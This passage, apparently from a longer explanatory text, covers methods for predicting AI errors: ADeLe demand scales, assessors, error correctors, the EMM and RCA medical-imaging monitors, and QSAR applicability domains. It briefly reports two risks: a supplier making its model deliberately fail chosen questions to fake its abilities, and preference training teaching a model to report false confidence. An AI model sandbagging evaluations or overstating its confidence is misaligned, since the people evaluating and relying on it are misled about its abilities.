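| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality, volume |

A puzzle about what Sally believes after Anne has moved her marble might be at level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, a tenth as many people can answer at each step up a scale, so about one person in 100 can answer at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5.

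The last two scales cover difficulty that has little to do with thinking. Atypicality measures how unlikely it is that the question has appeared in books or on the internet, since a model may answer a familiar question from memory. Volume measures how long the question takes. A model that gets each simple addition right 99% of the time gets ten of them all right only about 90% of the time, even though no single addition is harder. Unguessability, a separate measure, is the chance that a guess is wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

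Zhou and colleagues collected 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, or standard test sets, and had GPT-4o rate every question on every scale. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three of them rating each question, and settled their larger disagreements through discussion. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86, while the researchers' agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83.

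They then ran 15 language models on the questions: six from OpenAI, five from Meta and four smaller ones from DeepSeek. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002, an early OpenAI model, to 84% for o1, which reasons at length before answering.

These results give each model's ability on each scale, defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time. The score for knowledge of natural science, for example, uses only questions on which no other demand was higher. Llama 3.1 405B answered 62% of them correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Repeating the 699 hardest of these questions 500 times in the test would lower its average accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. An ability score therefore stays accurate when the mix of questions changes, but not when the model gets worse at questions of the same level.

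These results don't establish an error-free range of easy questions either. The fitted curves for the weakest models start well below 100% even at level 0, though that end of the curve is an extrapolation because every question in the collection makes some demand. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version that *Nature* published in 2026, reports that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding tests and below 15% on demanding ones. That difference is useful, but a model that scores 90% still gets one question in ten wrong.

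### How well the scales predict errors

For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained three assessors. The first was a random forest whose only inputs were the 18 demand levels and the unguessability score. The second was a random forest whose input was a numerical summary of the words in the question. The third was a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text. Training took 4 seconds for the first, 160 seconds for the second and 300 hours on a graphics processor for the third.

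The assessors were tested on familiar tasks, new tasks and new benchmarks. The familiar-task test used new questions from tasks that also appeared in training. The other two tests used whole tasks or whole benchmarks that had been left out of training. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks: AUROC / ECE | New tasks: AUROC / ECE | New benchmarks: AUROC / ECE |
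|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 / 0.01 | 0.81 / 0.02 | 0.75 / 0.04 |
| Summary of words | 0.81 / 0.03 | 0.74 / 0.05 | 0.48 / 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 / 0.04 | 0.79 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.12 |

On familiar tasks, the assessor that used demand levels separated successes from failures about as well as the fine-tuned Llama did, and its probabilities were off by about one percentage point on average. The differences grew as the questions became less familiar. On new benchmarks, the assessor that relied on words did slightly worse than guessing, presumably because it had learned associations between words and success that held only in some benchmarks. Demand levels carried over better because a level 4 in logical reasoning means much the same in a law exam as in a puzzle.

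*Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, stresses that the advantage over the fine-tuned Llama is mainly in calibration and that the gain in AUROC is marginal. That is fair for new tasks, where the AUROC is 0.81 against Llama's 0.79, but the gap is wider on new benchmarks, at 0.75 against 0.69.

An AUROC of 0.75 is still modest. If we pick one success and one failure at random from a new benchmark, the assessor ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The decline was steepest for the reasoning models. For o1, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think the main causes are that the training questions don't cover every combination of demands and that too few are hard enough to make the best models fail. They hypothesize that more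 varied questions will close the gap. The shortage of hard questions has probably worsened since, because newer models are stronger than o1 and would leave an assessor even fewer failures to learn from.

In its summary, Microsoft claims about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will perform, even on unfamiliar tasks. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama 3.1 405B, but these are AUROC values for familiar tasks. AUROC is a different measure from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct. On new benchmarks, the AUROC values are 0.83 and 0.82.

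The researchers used only questions with objective answers that a program could grade, so the results don't extend to tasks such as writing a speech. They removed questions that GPT-4o judged to be ambiguous, subjective or listed with a wrong answer. They then removed about 12% of the remainder because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not both give the same clear verdict on GPT-4o's answers. These steps reduce noise, but users also ask ambiguous questions, and an assessor may do worse on those. The last step may also partly explain why GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, since it removed questions where it was unclear whether GPT-4o had answered correctly.

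The official answers used as ground truth also needed checking. A researcher reviewed 50 questions whose official answers GPT-4o had rated as surely inaccurate, and agreed with GPT-4o in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and could not tell in 62%. An assessor trained on a faulty answer key learns to predict agreement with the key, which can differ from being correct.

Cost is another problem. The assessor trains in seconds, but GPT-4o has to rate every new question on 18 scales, with a separate prompt for each, before the assessor can make a prediction. If the inspected model is cheap, this could cost far more than running the model. Zhou and colleagues found that six well-chosen features predict almost as well, which would lower the cost. The ratings make most sense for deciding in advance whether a model suits a kind of work, since a company can rate a few hundred typical questions once.

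A dishonest supplier could also use the public rubrics to choose which questions its model should deliberately fail, creating a believable but false picture of the model's abilities. An assessor trained on those results would predict the faked performance rather than what the model can actually do.

### The model's own confidence

Many people would rather judge a language model's reliability from its own confidence. The model assigns a probability to each token it produces, and these probabilities can be used to estimate whether its answer is right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2022 study in which Zhou and others compared this method with a separate assessor on four sizes of GPT-3. The task was data wrangling, which means converting messy data from texts, forms and spreadsheets into a standard format. The assessor was a random forest that was given features of the input,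 the number of worked examples in the prompt, and the model's size and architecture.

GPT-3's own estimates were better than the assessor's at every model size. For the largest version, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.096 for the model's estimates and 0.125 for the assessor's. For the smallest, the scores were 0.122 and 0.144. Always guessing the largest version's average accuracy of 69% would have scored about 0.21, so both methods were informative.

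Self-estimates had an advantage in this comparison because they came after the model had produced its answer, while the assessor had seen only the question. But the assessor could reject a question before anyone paid to run the model. Rejecting every case to which the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the right answers.

Without the assessor, the model would have answered 552 of 1,000 cases correctly. The assessor rejected 214 cases, leaving about 544 right answers and 242 wrong ones, so coverage was 79% and selective risk fell from 45% to 31%. The assessor somewhat underestimated the model's chance of being right on the rejected cases. It gave each a chance below 1%, but about 8 of them, or nearly 4%, would have been right. This did little harm at so low a threshold, but a selective risk of 31% is too high for most uses, and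 a stricter threshold would have rejected more right answers.

GPT-3 also dates from before developers routinely trained language models on human preferences. OpenAI found in 2023 that such training made its model's calibration much worse, so an assessor might do better against a newer model's own confidence than it did against GPT-3's. The ADeLe experiment doesn't settle this, because it compares the demand levels with two other outside predictors rather than with a model's own confidence. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) begins to address the question by using the demand levels both to train assessors and to diagnose when different signals of reliability work or fail.

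Poor calibration alone is a weak reason to give up on self-reports. If a model's answers are right 70% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, a record of past answers is enough to correct the figure. Poor discrimination, where confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, is harder to fix, and an assessor with information about the task can help. An assessor could also use the model's confidence as a feature, but then it could only make predictions after the model has run.

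Using a separate assessor has two further advantages. A developer can train different assessors to predict safety, cost or response time, whereas a model's own confidence usually concerns only whether its answer is right. Training a separate assessor is also less likely to reward the wrong behavior. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* warns that when a model both answers and rates its own answers, a feedback loop with the user can encourage deception and manipulation. For example, if users prefer confident answers and the developer trains the model on their preferences, the model may learn to report high confidence whether or not it is right. An assessor trained only on graded results is not rewarded for pleasing users.

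The better choice depends on what the user can see and when they have to decide. If the user can see a model's token probabilities, the model's confidence is a strong starting point for judging a single answer, and the GPT-3 results suggest that a predictor using only question features may not do better. A buyer deciding whether to use a model at all for a kind of work needs an estimate that doesn't require running the model on every case.

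### Why not retrain the model?

One objection to assessors is that they are at best temporary tools. An assessor that can predict a model's errors has found a pattern in them, and a developer could use the same pattern to improve the model. This is a version of Deming's objection to inspection, and it is sometimes right.

The phone company's model fails on 60% of questions that require both doing arithmetic and reading a long document. If the company controls the model, it should collect more training examples of that kind, or give the model a calculator. Flagging such questions forever would be a waste, because people can answer them and a better model probably could too.

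An even simpler remedy for yes-or-no questions is to reverse every answer in the fourth row, which would make the company right 60% of the time instead of 40%. This works only when there are two possible answers. If a customer asks how much she owes, knowing that $43.10 is probably wrong doesn't reveal the right amount. Predicting an error usually takes less knowledge than correcting it, so having a good assessor doesn't mean that a better model can be built.

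Some errors are also impossible to remove. Suppose a model forecasts whether patients will recover from an operation. 95% of patients under 60 recover and 60% of older patients do, and no available measurement helps predict which ones. The best possible model forecasts recovery for everyone, and further training can't improve it. A doctor can still learn from an assessor that the forecast is right for 95% of younger patients but only 60% of older ones.

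Like Deming's advice, the objection doesn't help buyers who can't retrain their supplier's model. Even the owner may hesitate, because retraining a large model is expensive and the new version may make mistakes that the old one didn't. The owner therefore has to test the model again, and any assessor has to learn from a new record of successes and failures, because the old record no longer describes the model.

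Finally, a user may want to abstain from using some of the model's answers. Retraining can raise a model's accuracy from 90% to 95%, but the remaining errors may be the ones that matter most, and unless the model is perfect, somebody still has to decide which answers to send to a person. The objection therefore supports improving a model whose errors are learnable, if you own it, but it is a weak argument against also having an assessor.

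### Error correctors with guarantees

In *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (2024), Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues add a small "corrector" that accepts or rejects the inspected model's decisions without changing the model. They argue that retraining large models is expensive and often fails to fix the errors. Despite its name, the corrector doesn't supply the right answer, but it has a provable performance guarantee, which an ordinary assessor lacks.

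For each label the model can give, the guarantee sets a minimum probability that the corrector accepts the label when it is right, which limits false alarms. It also sets a minimum probability that the corrector rejects the label when it is wrong, which limits misses.

The method reduces the model's internal data about an input to a single number, chosen so that it tends to be low for errors. It then sets a threshold so that a share Δ of M known errors falls at or below it. The corrector rejects any new input whose number is at or below the threshold.

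It would be too optimistic to expect exactly the share Δ of new errors to fall there, since the M known errors are only a sample. A standard result in statistics, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, states that the sample's distribution differs from the true one by more than ε anywhere with a probability of at most 2e^(−2Mε²). If the difference is no more than ε, the corrector rejects at least Δ − ε of new errors. The probability of rejecting a new error is therefore at least

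(Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²))

for any choice of ε, and the guarantee uses the ε that makes this largest. With Δ at 90%, 100 known errors guarantee a rejection rate of about 73%, and 1,000 guarantee about 84%. No assumption about the shape of the distribution is necessary, which is why the figures are so cautious. But the new cases must come from the same distribution as the known errors, so the guarantee lapses under distribution shift.

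Tyukin and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier that sorted photographs of broken Roman pottery into five types of vessel. Labelled photographs were scarce for two of the types, and the classifier performed poorly. We calculate from the published results that it was right on about 42% of the 887 test photographs. It assigned 569 of them to a type called Dr37, but only 182 were of that type.

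With the correctors in place, the system accepted 157 decisions, of which 49 were wrong. The error rate among accepted decisions (selective risk) fell from 58% to 31%, and the share of decisions accepted (coverage) fell to 18%. The correctors rejected about 90% of the errors but also about 70% of the right answers. An archaeologist would still have to identify most of the pieces by hand.

For two types, the corrector also accepted a larger share of errors in the test than the guarantee allowed. For Dr35, the limit was 39%, but the corrector accepted 7 of 12 errors, or 58%. For Dr38, the limit was 46%, and it accepted 11 of 15, or 73%. Tyukin and colleagues attribute this to the small number of errors in the test. That is plausible for Dr35 but less convincing for Dr38, because if the true rate were no higher than 46%, a result that bad would occur only about 3% of the time. Another possible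 cause is that the proof requires the single number to be chosen independently of the known errors, and for lack of data the researchers used the same photographs for both. They acknowledge this and chose a method meant to limit its effect.

The researchers owned the pottery classifier, so they could have retrained it on the extra photographs instead of training a corrector. For Dr38, they had 742 real photographs to train the classifier and another 542 to train the corrector. Adding the second set to the first would have increased the classifier's training data for that type by 73%, but they don't report trying this. A corrector is easier to justify when somebody else owns the model, or when only dozens of errors are known, which is too few to retrain a large model but enough to set a threshold.

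## Monitors for AI that reads medical images

A hospital that buys an AI model to read scans usually gets only black-box access, so it can't attach a corrector that needs the model's internal data, like the one in the pottery experiment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,016 AI-enabled devices by December 2024, and 777 of them were radiology products, according to *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025).

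A monitor for these products can use only the scan and the product's answer. It can give the scan to several other models and count how many agree with the product. If the product draws outlines around organs, the monitor can instead test an outline by using it to outline the same organ in other scans.

### The Ensembled Monitoring Model

The Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) checks AI detectors of intracranial hemorrhage, or bleeding inside the skull, on head CT scans. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford describe how they built and tested it. The detector labels each scan as showing a hemorrhage or not. EMM runs the same scan through five submodels, which are image-recognition networks trained for the same task, and calculates the percentage that match the detector's result. This agreement level can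 be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.

Two of the submodels are ResNet networks and three are DenseNet networks, with between 101 and 201 layers. The researchers started with networks already trained to recognize ordinary photographs, adapted them to three dimensions and trained them on 18,370 head scans from a public competition in 2019. About 41% of the scans showed bleeding. Each submodel processes 30 neighboring slices at a time, slides this window through the scan and averages the resulting probabilities.

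EMM isn't an assessor, because its submodels don't learn from a record of the detector's successes and failures. The same five submodels can check any bleed detector, and only the thresholds for acting on their agreement depend on the detector. But each submodel has to do the detector's whole task, and a version for another disease would need its own labelled scans. Fang and colleagues found that EMM generally got better at spotting errors with more training data, up to about 10,000 scans, and with more submodels, up to four or five.

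The researchers converted agreement into three confidence levels, based on how accurate the commercial detector was at each level of agreement and on advice from expert radiologists.

| Detector's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | All 5 submodels agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleeding | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agrees |

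According to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), the three levels prompt the radiologist to proceed with certainty, take a closer look or seek a second opinion. For decreased confidence, the 2025 paper suggests the milder step of setting the detector's answer aside and reading the scan as usual.

EMM requires strong disagreement with the detector before it lowers confidence in a negative answer. If the detector reports no bleeding and four of the five submodels detect a bleed, EMM still rates the answer "similar confidence" because the fifth submodel agrees with the detector.

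### The test on 2,919 scans

The researchers tested EMM on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed bleeding. It monitored two detectors: an FDA-cleared commercial product whose design and training data are undisclosed, and the open-source model that came second in the 2019 competition. Because EMM's training scans came from the same competition, the researchers retrained the open-source model on half of the scans and trained EMM on the other half. They could not rule out that the commercial product had also been trained on those scans.

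The commercial detector was the more accurate of the two overall but found fewer bleeds. Based on the published counts, it had a sensitivity (the share of bleeds it found) of 60% and a specificity (the share of bleed-free scans it cleared) of 96%. It was wrong on 592 scans (20%), and 532 of these errors were missed bleeds. EMM sorted its answers as follows.

| Confidence level | Scans | Detector wrong | Error rate |
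|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 1,617 | 138 | 8.5% |
| Similar | about 1,120 | about 340 | about 30% |
| Decreased | about 180 | about 120 | about 65% |

The first row comes from the paper's own counts. We calculated the other two from the paper's reported accuracy gains, so they are approximate.

A hospital that accepted only the answers with increased confidence would have a coverage of 55% and a selective risk of 8.5%, compared with an error rate of 20% without the monitor. The warnings of decreased confidence are fairly reliable, since about two in three concern a wrong answer, but they cover only about a fifth of the detector's errors. More than half of the errors are in the middle group, where the label "similar confidence" overstates the answers' reliability, because they are wrong more often than the detector's answers in general.

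Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* stresses that EMM failed to catch a wrong answer in only 4% of cases. These were the 138 errors that all five submodels agreed with. They make up a small share of all scans but 23% of the detector's errors, and 117 of them were missed bleeds. Most of the 138 scans showed either an extremely faint bleed or something that closely resembled one, which led both the detector and the submodels to the wrong answer. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that unanimous agreement on a wrong answer could give doctors false confidence. Such shared errors weaken a vote more when the models' mistakes are more strongly correlated.

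The researchers also studied which scans produce full agreement, using 281 scans that radiologists had labelled in detail. In scans with bleeding, the volume of blood mattered most, and large bleeds or bleeds in several places brought more agreement. In scans without bleeding, the patient's brain volume, age and head rotation had the most influence, and features that mimic blood, such as calcification or a tumor, lowered agreement. These findings begin to map where predictions are reliable. A radiologist could learn from them that the detector and EMM are both weakest on small bleeds, where a second reader would be most useful.

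Where a model's predictions are reliable may differ between groups of patients. The 2026 brief reports that EMM's performance varied by gender, age and race. Fang and colleagues attribute these gaps to some groups being rare in the training data or to differences between the training and test patients.

### Why prevalence matters

Prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, strongly affects how far a doctor can trust a detector, even if the detector doesn't change. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 5% of patients have a bleed. Out of 1,000 patients, 50 have a bleed, and the detector finds 45 of them. The other 950 have none, but the detector reports a bleed in 95 of them. Of its 140 alarms, only 45, or 32%, are right.

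In general, if p is the prevalence, the share of alarms that are right is

p × sensitivity / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

| Prevalence | Bleeds found per 1,000 scans | Wrong alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 15% | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| 30% | 270 | 70 | 79% |

The detector's negative answers behave the other way. At 5% prevalence, 99.4% of them are right, because nearly all patients are healthy.

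Bleeding appeared in 45% of the scans in the EMM test set, a far higher rate than most departments see. When the researchers checked 8,935 of their hospital's scans from 2024, they found bleeding in 35% of inpatients, 9% of outpatients and 6.5% of emergency patients. They therefore resampled the test scans to prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%.

"Increased confidence" means very different things in these settings. From the published counts, we calculate that when the commercial detector reports a bleed and all five submodels agree, the report is correct 94% of the time at 30% prevalence but only 66% of the time at 5%. That is still better than the 46% for all of the detector's reports of bleeding at 5%, but a radiologist who proceeds "with certainty" will be wrong in about one case out of three. A percentage adjusted to the department's prevalence of bleeds would be more useful than a label.

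Prevalence also determines how many of the monitor's warnings are worthwhile. For reports of bleeding, Fang and colleagues found that reviewing the answers with decreased confidence improved the detector's accuracy by 4.7% of its original value at 30% prevalence, 11% at 15% and 38% at 5%. The corresponding false-alarm rates were 0.89%, 0.45% and 0.14%, and they concluded that the warnings were worthwhile at all three prevalences. For negative answers, they saw a clear benefit only at 30% prevalence, where the gain was 3.4% and the false-alarm rate was 1.1%. At 5%, the gain was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%.

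These comparisons are misleading because the percentages have different bases. The gains are relative to the detector's accuracy on one kind of answer, whereas the false-alarm rates seem to be shares of all scans, because they change with prevalence as such shares would. If those are the bases, the figures give approximately the following numbers per 10,000 scans.

| Prevalence | Wrong reports of bleeding that EMM flags | Right ones that it flags | Missed bleeds that EMM flags | Right negative answers that it flags |
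|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 84 | 89 | 229 | 110 |
| 15% | 98 | 45 | 115 | 130 |
| 5% | 113 | 14 | 37 | 140 |

At 30% prevalence, about half the warnings about reports of bleeding are false alarms, which is less impressive than 4.7% against 0.89%. At 5% prevalence, a radiologist would have to review 177 negative answers to find 37 missed bleeds, or about five reviews per missed bleed. Fang and colleagues consider this a poor trade-off. A hospital could reasonably disagree, because a missed bleed can kill the patient and a second look takes minutes.

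A hospital also has to use the right prevalence for each department. Warnings about negative answers helped where prevalence was high. Stanford Medicine's news page describes that setting as typical of emergency departments, but the hospital's own counts show that prevalence was high among inpatients and lowest among emergency patients. A reader who followed the news page would turn these warnings on in the emergency department and might leave them off on the wards, where they find the most bleeds.

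All these gains assume that the radiologist corrects every wrong answer that EMM flags. No radiologist used EMM in the experiment, so this assumption is untested, and it is optimistic for faint bleeds that people also find hard to see. The news page's statement that EMM increased clinicians' confidence in more than half of cases is also untested, because the study counted how often EMM assigned the increased-confidence label and did not measure clinicians' confidence.

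### Checking an outline without the true one

Voting works well for yes-or-no questions, but many imaging models instead draw outlines, a task called segmentation. For example, a model might outline a chamber of the heart so that a doctor can measure its volume. The usual measure of an outline's quality is the Dice coefficient, 2|A ∩ B|/(|A| + |B|), where A is the region inside the model's outline, B is the region inside the true one, and |A| is the number of pixels in A. It ranges from 0 for outlines with no overlap to 1 for identical outlines. If the model's outline encloses 900 pixels, the true outline encloses 1,000, and the two share 800, the Dice coefficient is 1,600/1,900, or about 0.84.

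Computing the Dice coefficient requires a true outline, which in practice an expert has to draw by hand. *Reverse Classification Accuracy* (Vanya Valindria and others, 2017) introduced a monitor, RCA, that estimates the coefficient for a new scan with no true outline. RCA trains a small segmentation model on only the new scan, treating the original model's outline as correct. It then runs the small model on reference scans whose true outlines are known and computes a Dice coefficient for each. The highest of these scores is the estimate for the original outline.

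If the original outline is good, the small model has learned what the heart looks like and should do well on at least one reference scan, probably that of a similar patient. If the original outline included part of the lung, the small model has learned to label lung as heart and will probably do badly on every reference scan. The monitor uses the best score instead of the average because even a perfect outline of one heart may not help much with a very different one.

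A large early test of the method used UK Biobank, a British research project that collects too many scans for anyone to check every outline by eye. Robinson, Valindria and colleagues (2019), in *Automated quality control in image segmentation*, used 100 heart scans from Hammersmith Hospital in London as the reference set. They stretched each reference scan to line up with the new scan, instead of training a small model, and applied the same stretch to the reference scan's true outline. They compared each stretched outline with the model's outline and took the best match as the estimate. They called an outline good if its Dice coefficient was at least 0.7, a threshold they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

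In the first experiment, the researchers weakened a segmentation model to get 400 outlines of varying quality from 100 scans that also had verified outlines. RCA sorted 99% of them correctly into good and poor. The second experiment used about 4,800 UK Biobank scans that experts had outlined by hand, and RCA sorted 95% correctly. The third imitated real use, with 7,250 scans that had no hand-drawn outlines but that people had graded by eye. RCA's estimates agreed well with those grades.

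Most of the outlines may have been good, so an accuracy of 95% doesn't show how many poor ones the method missed. The large experiment does show that the method still works on scans from a different source than its reference scans, which had finer resolution and thinner slices than UK Biobank's.

RCA needs only the scan and the outline, so it works on a black-box product, and its 100 reference scans are far fewer than the thousands that EMM learned from. But the reference set must resemble the new patients. If a model correctly outlines a heart with a rare malformation, no reference heart may match it, and RCA will give the good outline a low score. Robinson and colleagues argue that underestimating quality may be better than overestimating it. In other words, false alarms may be better than misses, which makes sense when a person can recheck the rejected outlines.

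Lining up every reference scan is too slow for use while a patient waits. *ConfIC-RCA* (Cosarinsky, Billot and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the process with in-context segmentation models, such as UniverSeg and Meta's SAM 2. Given an example scan with its outline, these models can draw the same kind of outline on another scan without further training. The monitor uses the new scan and the outline being checked as the example, and has the model outline the reference scans. It also picks the reference scans most similar to the new one, so it needs fewer of them. The paper tests this on ten tasks covering various organs and types of scan. Earlier versions of RCA had been used only for normal anatomy, not for lesions, which are harder because their shapes are irregular.

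The 2025 method also gives a range for the Dice coefficient instead of a single estimate. To set the width of the range, the monitor needs calibration scans, which have both a model's outline and a true one. Suppose there are 99. For each, RCA produces scores on the reference scans, and the monitor takes a low value l and a high value h from their spread. If y is the true Dice coefficient, the monitor computes

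s = max(l − y, y − h)

which is positive if y falls outside the range from l to h. For a guarantee of 90%, it sorts the 99 values of s and takes the 90th smallest, q. The range for a new scan is then l − q to h + q.

If a new scan has l = 0.78 and h = 0.90, and q is 0.03, the range is 0.75 to 0.93. A hospital with a floor of 0.7 could accept this outline because the whole range is above the floor. If the range were 0.66 to 0.88, the hospital should send the outline to a person, even though the middle of the range is 0.77. This is the same guard band as before, except that its width varies from scan to scan.

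The range is guaranteed to contain the true value for at least 90% of scans. Like the corrector's guarantee, this one no longer holds under distribution shift, which a new scanner could cause. The 90% is also an average over all scans, so the ranges may contain the true value much less often for rare cases. Calibrating separately for each group would help, but it would require more hand-drawn outlines.

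### How hospitals monitor these tools now

Most hospitals use nothing as elaborate as EMM or RCA. Chow, Lee and Wu interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring their AI tools, mostly because the tools were still in early trials. The researchers had sought radiologists with experience or interest in AI, so hospitals in general may well have been monitoring less. In a 2022 survey they cite, 58% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's diagnoses with the radiologist's.

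The most common method was to compare the AI's answers on old cases with the radiologists' reports by hand. This is simple but slow, and it treats the report as correct. If the radiologist saw the AI's answer before writing the report, an AI error that misled the radiologist will look like agreement. One radiologist in the United States used software to extract diagnoses from the reports automatically, which makes large reviews possible. Others doubted that such software was accurate enough, since its errors would mix with those of the AI being checked.

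A study by Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025) illustrates the labor involved. To evaluate a commercial bleed detector, they analyzed 52,719 head scans that it had processed in one year. Three junior doctors labelled 500 of the scans, less than 1%, by hand for bleeding and for 36 subgroups, so some subgroups must have had very few labelled cases.

Some departments ask radiologists to report AI errors through a folder for interesting cases, a form that opens from a QR code, or a button for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI. The radiologists recognized that busy people don't press the button, and that those who do tend to press it when the AI is wrong. The reports can help a hospital learn what kinds of mistakes the AI makes, but the error rate among them is a poor estimate of the AI's overall error rate.

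Lack of time and money was the most common complaint. One radiologist did the work unpaid. Another said the supplier had neither suggested how to monitor the AI nor set up a way to give feedback. The same radiologist wanted a definition of an "AI adverse event", since hospitals have an established way to report harm from drugs but not from software. Chow and colleagues found little use of statistical methods such as tracking changes in the AI's answers over time. EMM could provide another measure to track, since a lasting drop in agreement may mean that the patients or scanners have changed. A control chart could separate such a drop from ordinary variation.

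In their 2026 brief, Fang and colleagues argue that individual hospitals can't handle monitoring alone. They want policymakers to consider making suppliers enable monitoring before their AI can be deployed, and suggest that the American College of Radiology include real-time monitoring in the accreditation process it is developing for AI. This would help small hospitals most. But suppliers have an interest in good results, so a hospital or an outside body would still need to see the monitor's record of misses.

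### Effects on patients

There is little evidence on whether monitors improve patients' health, and no trial has clearly shown that one does. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of medical AI after its development. Of 1,214 records, only 18 studies met their criteria, and few of those observed monitoring in live use. They conclude that trials of monitoring systems are "largely absent", although the number of trials of medical AI itself is growing quickly. The search left out preprints and hospitals' internal reports, so it may have missed some work. Some studies measure how the detectors themselves affect clinical outcomes, but this doesn't show whether monitoring them helps. For example, Kotovich, Twig and colleagues (2023), in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*,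 examined the effect of using a bleed detector.

The studies that El Arab and colleagues collected give reasons to expect some benefit from monitoring. In one, monitoring linked a tool's false positives to the make of scanner and to flaws in the images, and recorded a case in which a doctor had probably trusted the AI too much. Another found clinically important changes in the data that barely changed average performance. But monitoring can also mislead. If a model warns that a patient is likely to deteriorate and doctors prevent it, the warning will look like a false alarm in the records. Retraining the model on those records could make it worse.

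A trial could show radiologists EMM's confidence levels for a random half of scans and compare how many bleeds they miss in each half. If 5% of scans show a bleed, EMM flags about 37 of the bleeds that the detector misses in 10,000 scans, and a careful radiologist would find many of those without a warning. So the trial would probably need tens of thousands of scans to detect a difference in missed bleeds, and it would need many more to detect a difference in deaths or disability.

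## Domain limits for chemistry and materials models

EMM and RCA check a prediction after the model has made it. Chemists more often define in advance the kinds of substance for which a model is supposed to work, which they call the model's applicability domain. The inspector can then be a simple program that checks whether a new substance lies inside that domain.

### The OECD principle

A company that wants to sell a new chemical may have to find out whether it poisons fish. The company can expose fish to the chemical or use a model that predicts toxicity from the molecule's structure. Chemists call such a model a quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR).

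The OECD's member countries agreed on what a regulator should know about a QSAR before relying on it. Their *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) list five items: a clear statement of what the model predicts, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of accuracy and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. The note on the domain explains that it is included because these models simplify chemistry, so they can be reliable only for certain structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action.

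*Qualitative or Quantitative structure-activity relationship ((Q)SAR)*, a part of the EU's chemicals regulation reproduced by REACH Online, allows a company to use a model's result instead of a test only if the substance falls within the model's applicability domain. The model must also be scientifically valid, the result must be adequate for classifying the substance or assessing its risk, and the company must document the method.

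The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023), a guide for regulators, describes a model's domain as the range of structures and predicted values within which the model has a given reliability. It lets the developer choose how to draw the boundary, and notes that a narrower domain generally improves the model's measured performance. A developer can therefore lower selective risk (the error rate on accepted predictions) by reducing coverage, so a regulator should look at accuracy and domain together. Earlier OECD guidance (2007) says that a validated model is not reliable for every chemical, and that a wrong prediction outside a mechanistic model's domain does not make the model invalid.

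The 2023 framework has regulators assess each prediction as well as the model. They should normally disregard a prediction if the substance is clearly outside the model's domain. One exception is when nobody can test the substance but the regulator still needs a number. If a developer limits a model to certain classes of organic chemicals and a range of physical properties, a substance from another class is outside the domain even if all its physical properties are within the range.

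When a substance lies near the boundary of a model's domain, or the documentation doesn't make clear which side it is on, the regulator has to rely more on other evidence, such as how well the model predicts similar substances and whether other models agree. The regulator rates the uncertainty of each item as low, medium or high and gives more weight to the important ones. By default, a prediction with low or medium overall uncertainty is acceptable. Even a good prediction may not settle which side of a legal limit a substance is on. If the limit for solubility is 0.10 mg per litre and a model predicts 0.09 with high uncertainty, the substance could still be on either side.

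ECHA, the European Chemicals Agency, describes the framework as a record of how it evaluated QSAR results over ten years. It gives the example of a company that submits two predictions, only one of which counts because the other is unreliable and outside the domain.

### Four ways to draw the boundary

Suppose a developer trains a model on five molecules, each described by its size and oiliness on scales from 0 to 10. Four are small and not very oily, at (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The fifth is large and oily, at (8, 8).

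The simplest boundary uses the range of each feature in the training data. Here both features run from 1 to 8, so the domain is a square. The square includes a large molecule with little oiliness, at (8, 1), although the training data contains nothing like it.

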